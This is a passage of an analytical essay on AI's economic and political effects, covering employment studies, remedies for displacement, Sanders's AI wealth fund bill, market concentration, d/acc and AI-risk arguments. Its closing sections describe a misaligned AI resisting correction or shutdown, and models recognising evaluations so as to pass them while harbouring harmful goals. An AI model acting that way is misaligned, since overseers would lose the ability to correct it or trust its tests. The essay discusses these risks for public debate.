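Other models describe the years before that point. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn a wage equal to the price of the AI alternative while companies are switching over. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a company pays a person more than it would pay to rent a machine only if the person's advantages outweigh the machine's on the abilities that company needs. People who are good at coordination move into teams of AI systems and keep their jobs, while people who are better at producing things themselves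 leave employment. Wages fall for both groups along the path the paper plots.

The conclusions of models like these depend mainly on the assumption that AI will be able to do nearly everything. The founders of Mechanize and socialists who want full automation both accept that assumption.

### Benanav: slow growth rather than fast machines

Benanav set out his case in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). An industry's employment growth roughly equals its output growth minus its productivity growth. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 3 per cent, employment rises by about 2 per cent. If slower sales then reduce output growth to 1 per cent while productivity growth stays at 3 per cent, the industry loses about 2 per cent of its jobs each year. Workers who lose their jobs may blame the machines, even though the machines are improving no faster than before.

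Benanav thinks this is what happened to manufacturing in rich countries from the 1970s. More countries built factories, world markets could not absorb everything they made, and companies invested less. Workers moved into services, where productivity usually grows slowly, and nothing replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth. Because few people can afford to stay unemployed for long, many took insecure or part-time work. Benanav therefore expects widespread underemployment more than mass unemployment, with people working in worse jobs than they want.

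Benanav has a good argument about the 2010s, when many writers predicted a jobless future while productivity was growing slowly. If robots had been replacing workers at record speed, output per worker should have soared. The argument is weaker for the 2020s, because a new technology could have a different effect even after a long period of slow growth. His explanation and the automation theorists' could also both be true, since a worker who loses a job is in much more trouble when the economy is barely growing.

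### What the employment figures show

The strongest sign of an effect comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a Stanford study first released in August 2025, tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

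Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

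The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with tasks. Base pay has hardly changed, which suggests that companies are reducing the number of junior jobs rather than what those jobs pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or allow for interest rates, which some critics blame. But allowing for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. In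 their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

In 2025, Yale's Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American economy had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed about the same. The mix was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings, the method might miss a small disruption but would detect a large one.

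The lab reached the same conclusion in early 2026. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the lab's director, Martha Gimbel, who suspects some chief executives of blaming AI for cuts caused by their own mistakes. Employers attributed 55,000 American job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, only 4.5 per cent of the total. This figure depends on what companies choose to announce, so it would exclude companies that quietly stopped recruiting.

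The Stanford and Yale findings are largely consistent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall in this exposed group is about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which would barely change the national mix of occupations.

Government records show a similar pattern to the Stanford study. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used American employers' records and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed industries in each state in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the theory that AI was replacing people, because hardly any company could have reorganised its work around a chatbot in early 2023. Employers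 may have held back in anticipation, or something else may have changed around the same time.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But terminations fell too, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively was not clearly different from that at other companies.

The best evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly records of their pay and hours. They could rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers were reorganising tasks instead, and some people who used AI had moved to better-paid occupations. But the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could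 do much work on their own, and a survey of existing workers leaves out graduates who were never hired.

#### Unemployment in 2026

Unemployment figures are harder to reconcile. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that American unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, particularly for the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. The Dallas Fed, another regional branch of the American central bank, attributes young workers' lower employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from college. It sees little sign that low job-finding rates among the unemployed are responsible.

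Fairlie and Wu examined unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. The monthly household survey they used includes few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a modest rise. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café as employed, so these figures don't measure the underemployment Benanav predicts.

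*Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) comes closest to testing Benanav's view. It examines why Americans have been leaving unemployment more slowly since July 2023. The slowdown was sharpest among people with a strong attachment to work and a highly exposed occupation. But workers in less exposed occupations account for about half the overall decline, and those in highly exposed ones for at most a third. So far, then, a generally weak job market has mattered more than AI. This supports Benanav's instinct to look beyond machines, although three years is too short a period to confirm his theory about the past five decades.

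All these studies depend on rankings that may be wrong. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that measures of which jobs AI could affect often disagree with measures of where people use it. On balance, AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not yet displaced workers across the economy. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* points out that young people need help with a bad job market whether or not AI caused it.

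We can't learn much about full automation from this evidence, because employment records cover the AI that companies have already adopted, mostly chatbots. The bigger threat may come from businesses that rebuild whole processes around AI. Brookings reports that in about half of conversations with the Claude chatbot, people wanted help doing a task, while business customers using Claude through their own software wanted the task automated in 77 per cent of cases. Gimbel expects the next serious test to come in a recession, when companies have more reason to replace staff.

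### Comparing the remedies

Retraining makes most sense if the optimists are right. One of the 20 people the company dismissed could retrain for a new occupation, provided it has vacancies and AI doesn't automate it first. Borovičková and Macaluso caution that courses for workers in occupations exposed to AI would not reach most of the people who account for the slowdown in job finding.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who has to take a lower-paid job. If a dismissed worker goes from $1,000 a week to $700, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay her $150 a week for a year or two. The United States once ran a scheme like this for some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Wage insurance gives people a reason to accept a new job quickly, but it pays nothing to someone who can't find one. It also wouldn't help graduates who never got a first job, and the evidence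 is most worrying for graduates.

A law that shortened the working week at full pay would push every company in the example towards employing 100 people for four days a week. It would work best where productivity has risen enough to make up for the lost day. A care home whose staff can't wash and feed residents any faster would have to hire more people and find the money to pay them. Shorter hours also help only while employers still need people to work the remaining hours.

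A basic income is the obvious remedy if human labour loses its value, because it would reach everyone, including people no employer wants. But paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of the country's output, and few people could live well on the payment alone. Most tax revenue now comes from wages, so a government facing full automation would have to raise much more from profits, land or computing. Benanav objects that a basic income leaves investors in charge of what the economy produces, and that they could bring on a crisis by investing less if they disliked the taxes that paid for it.

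Daron Acemoglu would rather change the technology than compensate people for its effects. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), he argues that digital technology has increased inequality over the past 40 years, and that AI will do the same unless society redirects it from excessive automation towards "pro-worker AI". For example, a tool could help an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault, so that she can take on more difficult work. Governments could encourage such tools by funding research, buying the tools themselves, and changing taxes that make software cheaper to use than staff.

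His idea fits the Stanford finding that young people's jobs have declined mainly where AI substitutes for workers. But one general-purpose model can both assist workers and replace them. The electrician's tool helps her today, but its next version might guide an untrained person or a robot through the whole repair. So redirection probably delays displacement and improves many jobs, but it can't preserve the value of human labour if machines become better and cheaper at everything.

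### Who could still bring them about?

Workers won many of their past gains by threatening to stop work. In the example, a strike by all 100 people used to halt all the company's sales. If AI agents could fill half the orders during a strike, it would cost the owner much less, but the staff would still lose their wages. Jacobin describes the fear on the left that new technology weakens workers' bargaining power with management in this way, leading to lower pay and worse conditions.

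The shift from dismissals to reduced hiring makes resistance even harder. When a company sacks 20 people, their colleagues know them and may strike to get them back. Nobody has a grievance if the company instead leaves 20 jobs unfilled as people retire. The graduates who would have got those jobs don't know they missed out, and they can't strike because they were never hired. Some socialists demand that nobody be laid off because of AI, but that would not help these graduates either.

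Some hope that owners will support a basic income out of self-interest. Jacobin makes the familiar argument that if nobody is earning, nobody can buy what the robots make. But individual owners have little reason to act on this, because each would prefer that somebody else fund the income. An economy could also reorganise around what the rich and governments want to buy, including more data centres. Such an economy would be very unequal, but it wouldn't necessarily collapse.

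The best reason to think the remedies remain possible is that people without jobs would still have votes. Rogelberg cites a poll from August 2025 in which 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would put people out of work permanently. Pensioners are a precedent, since few of them can strike, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in states that collect most of their taxes from other people's work. A government that got most of its revenue from a handful of AI companies might pay more attention to those companies, which could threaten to move, than to its voters.

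Anyone who wants both faster AI and generous support for displaced workers therefore needs to secure the support early, while workers still have leverage. A legislature could pass a law that automatically raises taxes on capital, and the payments they fund, as the share of income going to wages falls. The law would cost almost nothing if the optimists are right. A later government could repeal it, but by then most voters might be receiving the money.

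## Who should own and control AI?

A government that wants AI companies to support displaced workers can tax them every year or become a part-owner. In June 2026 the senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public should own half of every large AI company. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI gets its value from humanity's books, songs, code and research, and that companies mostly took this material without asking or paying. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and he has proposed a moratorium on data centres. But socialists who want more automation usually want common ownership too, and his bill shows in unusual detail what that might involve.

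### Half the shares

The bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or very large models. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of its shares. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. It would lose no cash, so it could keep buying chips, but its existing shareholders' stakes would halve. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would also lose half their voting power.

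Suppose such a company is worth $1 trillion and pays out 4 per cent of its value each year. The public's half would bring in $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million residents. But the fund would own shares in many companies, and Sanders's office estimates that these shares would be worth $7 trillion in total (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of that a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each resident. Most of the $7 trillion is probably in chip makers and data centres, since the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2026) values half of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini business at just over $1 trillion.

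The companies would have to earn this money first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies make no profit. To give the public $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the same dividends. Large American companies usually pay dividends of little more than 1 per cent of their market value, and at 1 per cent each resident would get about $200. The public's representatives could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and new data centres. The payments would also vary from year to year. Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

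In *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders told NPR that seats on company boards matter more than the payments. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, with no more than four from one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The directors the commission appointed to company boards could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit.

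With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one on its own. It could stop a company from doing something harmful, but it would struggle to make one do something useful, such as concentrate on preventive medicine. This is much less steering than Williams and Srnicek wanted.

Even the commission's power to block might not let it delay several companies at once, because the bill would forbid it to use its votes in ways that coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. This rule is presumably aimed at price-fixing, but if the commission told OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models together, a court might well call that coordination. The commission could still hold back one company while the other went ahead, but that would do much less for safety.

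The bill would probably also slow AI by making it more expensive to raise money. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. If the trillion-dollar company raised $100 billion, the new investors and the fund would each receive shares worth $100 billion. The company would then be worth $1.1 trillion, so the existing shares would have fallen from $1 trillion to $900 billion. Private owners hold half of those shares, so they would lose $50 billion. Many would rather borrow the money or build less.

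### The government as part-owner

Owning half the industry would also give the government a reason to protect it. Nathan Sanders and Schneier make this objection from the left in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). If the chip company Nvidia grew in value from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund would gain as much as the private shareholders, so its managers would support chip sales just as eagerly. Sanders and Schneier think Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute similarly doubts that a government can regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

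People's Policy Project replies that some critics accuse state-owned companies of chasing profit and others accuse them of ignoring it. In practice, how much these companies pursue profit depends on what officials want. Equinor, an energy company two-thirds owned by the Norwegian state, makes large profits, while the US Postal Service loses money or breaks even for the sake of other goals.

This is true, but what officials want depends partly on what they have promised. If the fund paid for millions of people's health care, a commissioner who vetoed a lucrative but dangerous model would put their care at risk. So the more generous the fund became, the harder it would be to use it to restrain AI.

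Sanders and Schneier would pursue the two aims separately. They would raise money with taxes, such as one on the energy data centres use, and influence the industry through a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model trained on licensed data with a public supercomputer. But tax revenue also rises when the industry grows, so their plan has a milder form of the problem they found in the fund. They also admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best private models, and a public model can put pressure on private companies only if their customers would consider switching to it.

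Other critics worry that the government would have too much power over AI companies. The economist Dean Baker asked why any progressive would want to give President Trump more power. People's Policy Project answers that Trump doesn't need shares to control a company, since he made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model without owning any. It adds that he has done little with the state-owned enterprises he already oversees, such as the railway company Amtrak. But millions of voters ask chatbots questions, so a president would have far more to gain from influencing the answers than from interfering with a railway.

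Trump and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, have suggested a voluntary public stake in AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, set out the idea of a tax paid in shares, which Sanders adopted. They expect that in a voluntary deal, negotiated in private, companies would give the government non-voting shares or a cut of the revenue in return for lighter regulation. This would be worse than either full private ownership or Sanders's plan, because the government would profit from the companies' growth but have no vote to restrain them.

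Sanders's version may also be illegal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that it would violate the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take private property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But Maryland took only a tenth of the empty shells, much less than the half of a company and its votes that Sanders's plan would take.

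Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, objects that the moral argument for the fund would let the government claim a share of almost every business, since almost all of them build on government-funded research or use public infrastructure. AI companies differ in degree, since they copied people's work directly and on an enormous scale. But that seems a better reason to pay those people, many of whom are foreign, than to pay every American the same amount.

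### Socialists against socialists

Jacobin published a series of articles on the plan in the summer of 2026, in which Dustin Guastella and Ben Burgis both supported nationalisation. In *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, Guastella warns that AI investment may be the biggest speculative bubble of all time. If it bursts and taxpayers have to rescue the industry, he thinks they should own it afterwards, unlike in the 2008 crisis. Sanders would instead take the shares while they are expensive, at no cost to the Treasury, and his bill bans using the fund for bailouts. Under Guastella's approach, the public might get whole companies cheaply but would probably take on their debts too.

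Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues for going further than half. It points out that executives who predict AI will ruin huge numbers of livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. This is a good answer to those executives, but it gives nobody else a reason to support nationalisation if the predictions are wrong.

One reply, Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, calls it "pure fantasy" to assume that a state-owned AI industry would do what the public wants. It would not leave the decisions to elected officials either. It focuses instead on who is affected by AI and how deeply, and suggests that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest stake. This standard would be difficult to apply. If a hospital considers software that reads scans, the radiologists might lose their careers, while thousands of patients might get their diagnoses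 a week sooner. Somebody would have to decide how much each group's vote should count, and that decision would probably settle the outcome.

According to the same article, the economist Cecilia Rikap thinks American nationalisation would be a "nationalist trap" because people all over the world supplied the data. John Case made a related argument on the CPUSA website in June, though his opinions aren't necessarily the party's. In April, Sanders had hosted a forum where American, Canadian and Chinese scientists discussed the dangers of superintelligence. Case fears that nationalisation would reinforce the rivalry between countries that the forum was meant to reduce. He wants to internationalise AI and its energy supply but doesn't explain how.

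Case also believes that profit comes only from human labour, so profits should disappear as AI replaces workers. If he is right, a fund of AI shares would be a poor way to support people who lose their jobs.

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* gives a more radical reply, rejecting the neutrality thesis and calling for a socialist movement against AI. It argues that skills give workers bargaining power only while employers have no cheaper way to get the same knowledge. Investors spend billions on AI to provide that cheaper way, and changing who owns AI wouldn't change its purpose.

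This reply points to a weakness in Sanders's plan, which would give the public a half stake in the companies that sell AI but no stake in the companies that buy it. An insurance office that processed claims with a model from a half-public company would have the same reason to dismiss half its staff. The commission could refuse to sell the model for that purpose, but the office could buy a foreign one. But cheap knowledge can also help workers. A cleaner who can't afford a lawyer gains if a chatbot can explain her employment contract, even though the chatbot weakens the lawyer's position.

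Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (August 2026) suggested purpose trusts as an alternative to state ownership. Such a trust owns a company to pursue a stated aim rather than to make money for particular people. Different trusts could have different aims, so no single government would decide what AI is for. Each trust would still need someone able to enforce its aim. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days.

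### Do innovators keep only 2 per cent?

Libertarians reject all of these plans. The R Street Institute opposes both outright government ownership and smaller public stakes, arguing that they treat AI as too important to leave to competition and "decentralized experimentation". On this view, the public doesn't need shares because competition already gives it most of the benefit through better products and lower prices.

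The usual evidence is the figure Andreessen cites, that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. It comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus couldn't value every invention separately, so he used figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When an invention cuts production costs, the company can lower its price, which benefits customers, or keep the price up and earn more than the normal return on its capital. Nordhaus compared productivity with prices and profits, and estimated that companies kept about 7 per cent of the saving at first, a share that then shrank by roughly 20 per cent a year as others copied the invention.

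For an invention that saves the same amount every year, the innovator's share of its total value is roughly

a × r / (r + k)

where a is the share kept at first, k is the rate at which it shrinks, and r is the rate at which people discount future money. With a at 7 per cent, k at 20 per cent and r at 9 per cent, the result is 2.2 per cent, which matches Nordhaus's estimate. But an AI company that kept 30 per cent at first and lost only 5 per cent of it a year would end up with about 19 per cent. So it matters a great deal how quickly competitors can copy AI.

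Early figures for chatbots favour the optimists. Researchers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across 82.3 million users, that amounts to about $97 billion in benefits for 2024, according to slides by the economist Avinash Collis, published by Ivey Business School. AI companies' revenue from these tools in the United States was only about $7 billion, so users received around 93 per cent of the combined benefits and revenue. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that the average had risen to $124.50 by March 2026, with 115 million users, which implies a benefit of $172 billion a year.

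The median user wanted only $11.40 in 2026, so a small number of people account for most of the benefit in these averages. The surveys also leave out what displaced workers lose. And part of users' gain comes from investors, who have been paying for services that AI companies sell below cost. If prices rise once that money runs out, the companies' share will rise too.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century, so it is compatible with huge profits in the early years of a technology. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that large, vertically integrated companies captured the first gains in almost every technological revolution, including the railways and the internet. If AI were eventually worth $100 trillion to the world, a 2 per cent share would give its innovators $2 trillion, which they could use to influence elections. Much of the socialist complaint concerns power,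 which Nordhaus's figure does not measure.

### *Silicon Empires* and open models

In *Silicon Empires* (2025), Srnicek argues that AI strengthens the existing technology giants. Čerkez's *AI interregnum*, a review in Radical Philosophy, summarises the evidence. Srnicek divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud data centres, models and applications. Nvidia has up to 92 per cent of the market for the processors AI depends on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have about 64 per cent of the cloud market. As many as 96 organisations released models in 2023, but many of these apparent rivals depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for both money and computing. Those three companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI that year.

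The large companies can also gain control without buying other companies. Srnicek describes them hiring a start-up's staff without acquiring the start-up, which avoids the scrutiny a merger would attract. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* treats investing in start-ups and renting out cloud computing as forms of control. A competition authority that looked only at ownership would miss much of this.

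Nordhaus's low figure depends on competitors copying innovations, which is easy in some layers of the AI industry and hard in others. Srnicek himself told The Blockchain Socialist that AI models have little lock-in and that customers switch to the best new model as soon as it appears. But a competitor to Nvidia or Google Cloud would need years and tens of billions of dollars. Users will therefore probably keep most of the benefit of cheaper models, while the owners of chips and data centres keep a larger share than the historical average.

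Srnicek has weaker evidence for the claim that AI hasn't disrupted the old giants. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced plans to go public at a valuation of a trillion dollars. Neither company existed in 2014. Both still depend on larger companies for computing, but they are now powerful themselves. The group of dominant companies seems to have grown because of AI but remained fairly small.

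Part of Sanders's bill deals with this more directly than the fund does. It would make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, so Google could no longer support Gemini with money from search advertising. But chips, data centres and models all count as AI businesses under the bill, so one company could still own all three.

Many libertarians and some socialists, including Srnicek, also put their hopes in open models, whose files anyone can download and run. Srnicek thinks they limit what companies can charge for closed models, because customers can switch. Running the best open models still takes a data centre's worth of computing, so people who use them depend less on OpenAI but almost as much as before on Nvidia and the cloud companies.

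The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Srnicek noticed companies retreating from them in 2026, when Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba both kept their newest models closed. He suspects that training has become too expensive for companies to give the models away. As of December, the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Srnicek would like countries that want independence from both American and Chinese companies to contribute to a shared collection of open models and the software around them. This is one of the more practical ideas in the debate because it doesn't require taking over any company, though somebody would still have to pay for the training.

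He also worries that people might use these models to attack critical infrastructure or create new viruses, and says he has no easy answer. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model. So the policy that best limits the power of a few companies may also give dangerous abilities to everyone else.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to resolve this conflict. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), written partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto, he proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, especially ones that don't rely on a central authority. His examples include air filters and rapid vaccines against pandemics, and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws.

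Buterin thinks the balance between attack and defence affects how free a society can be. If anyone can easily attack anyone else, people need a powerful state to protect them, and that state may abuse them. If defence is easy, small communities can look after themselves. One of his examples is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and helped local self-government survive. Socialists and libertarians could both accept this argument, since it concerns which technologies to build first and leaves open who should own them.

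Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, though. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. Defence may also be too slow. A company can release a more capable model within months, but replacing the ventilation in most of the world's offices and schools would take decades. If d/acc means waiting for that work to finish, it implies a long delay in releasing models that could help someone design a virus.

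Markets also underfund defence. An office owner who installs good air filters protects both the staff and the strangers they would have infected on the bus, but those strangers pay nothing for the filters. Governments or donors would have to fund much of Buterin's programme, so it fits less well with e/acc's reliance on free markets than its name suggests.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in case defence didn't keep up. One way would be to build AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve their use every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's. The proposal is surprisingly centralised for someone who distrusts central power, but it is more specific than Case's call to internationalise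 AI.

### Should people keep control at all?

All of these plans assume that people will keep making the important decisions. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize doubt this because they consider a transition to AI control nearly inevitable. Sanders himself mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could eventually act independently, with catastrophic consequences. People might also give up control deliberately, a little at a time.

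Letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society, but many decisions fall between the two. An AI system that chooses which patients get the next hospital beds is completing a task but also deciding who is more likely to live. A city could give AI control of its traffic lights, then its bus routes and then its budget without ever voting to let AI govern it.

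It may be more useful to ask whether people could take back decisions they have handed to AI. A council that lets AI time its traffic lights can return to the old system after a week. After twenty years, it may employ nobody who knows how to set the lights, and the roads may depend on timings no engineer could work out. The council would still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but would hardly dare to do so. Competition makes such dependence more likely, because a company that checks every decision by hand will be slower than one that doesn't.

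There is still a serious case for letting AI make some decisions. If an AI system reliably made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, more patients would die at a hospital that insisted on human judgement as a matter of principle. E/acc's founders go much further and would accept non-human successors to humanity. But someone can want AI to diagnose patients without wanting it to decide how much a country spends on hospitals, because that decision depends on people's values as well as on accuracy.

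Keeping humans in charge isn't necessarily democratic either, since those humans could be a few executives rather than the public. Sanders's bill at least specifies that seven commissioners would share control with the existing owners. The commissioners would have to judge whether a new model was safe to release, and they would probably need AI to help them understand the test results. If they came to approve whatever the AI recommended, the public would still receive its dividends, but its votes would no longer give it any control.

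## How each tradition answers warnings of catastrophe

People could also lose control of AI without ever agreeing to give it up. This is the fear behind the best-known safety argument, which in its simplest form makes four claims:

- Developers may build AI systems that are more capable than people at planning, persuasion, research and most other things that bring power.
- Nobody knows how to set the goals of such a system reliably.
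- A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
- Because it was more capable than they were, it could succeed, and people might never get a second chance.

Developers train a language model by rewarding behaviour they like, not by writing its aims into it line by line, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A pupil who wants to learn and one who only wants high marks will both study for an exam, and their teacher may not be able to tell them apart until they get a chance to cheat.

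In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared an AI that harms people without hating them to an engineer who has nothing against ants but whose hydroelectric scheme floods an anthill. Lovely also answers the common suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. He argues that by the time a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and people might find it easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

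Another safety argument concerns misuse. Someone could use a capable and perfectly obedient AI to design a virus or shut down a power grid. This argument doesn't depend on what the AI's goals are, so people can accept it even if they find the idea of an AI takeover absurd.

### Andreessen and the toaster

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his investment firm, a16z, published in June 2023, Marc Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He thinks AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He argues that living things fight for survival because evolution made them that way, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control.

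But the safety argument is about what a system does, whether or not it is alive. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it still blocks its opponent's plans. An AI agent can likewise work around whatever is in the way of its task, including a person. Andreessen also predicts in the same essay that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", a far larger role than a toaster's.

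He has a better point when he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He wants to know what would prove the warnings false, and says the usual answer is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and no number of uneventful years can disprove a warning that has no date.

Researchers can test parts of the argument, though, such as whether training gives models goals that nobody intended and whether models deceive people to reach them. A structural engineer can predict from tests of the steel that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried. Nobody has an equally good theory of how results from today's AI will apply to much more capable systems, which is a real weakness in the safety argument. But optimists lack such a theory too, and Andreessen's claim that technology "doesn't destroy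 jobs and never will" is at least as hard to test.

Testing has also become harder now that models can recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. Her test passes 95 per cent of harmless models and 20 per cent of harmful ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 17 per cent. But if harmful models could recognise the test and pass it 90 per cent of the time, a pass would only lower the chance to about 49 per cent.

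Andreessen could fairly object that this makes the fear hard to refute. But it makes safety just as hard to establish, and it gives researchers a reason to look for better evidence, such as signs of deception inside the model.

Techno-optimists who count the deaths that delaying AI would cause should readily take seriously the warning that AI could kill the same patients they hope it will cure. Andreessen seems unable to accept even this argument, largely because he distrusts the people who make it. He calls concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult and says that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". Some critical scholars also compare these warnings to religion. Just Tech, a site of the Social Science Research Council, matches stories of AI doom to the stages of a prophecy, including a warning and a period of trials. This resemblance doesn't show that the warnings are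 false, since a flood forecast also warns of disaster and tells people to prepare, and it can be correct.

A 2022 survey that Lovely cites is also evidence against the charge of being a cult. Nearly half of the machine learning researchers who answered thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Many of them were building the technology, though they could still be wrong.

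Andreessen and others like him are hardly receptive to a demand to stop until someone proves that AI is safe. Their objection is reasonable, because nobody can prove that any powerful technology is safe. A demand for specific evidence before a specific release would be harder for them to dismiss.

### Andreessen and Yudkowsky, premise by premise

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists diverge. They used long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them with prominent people in AI. Their original analysis, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes and found 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. In 2026 they extended it and published a comparison of Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field.

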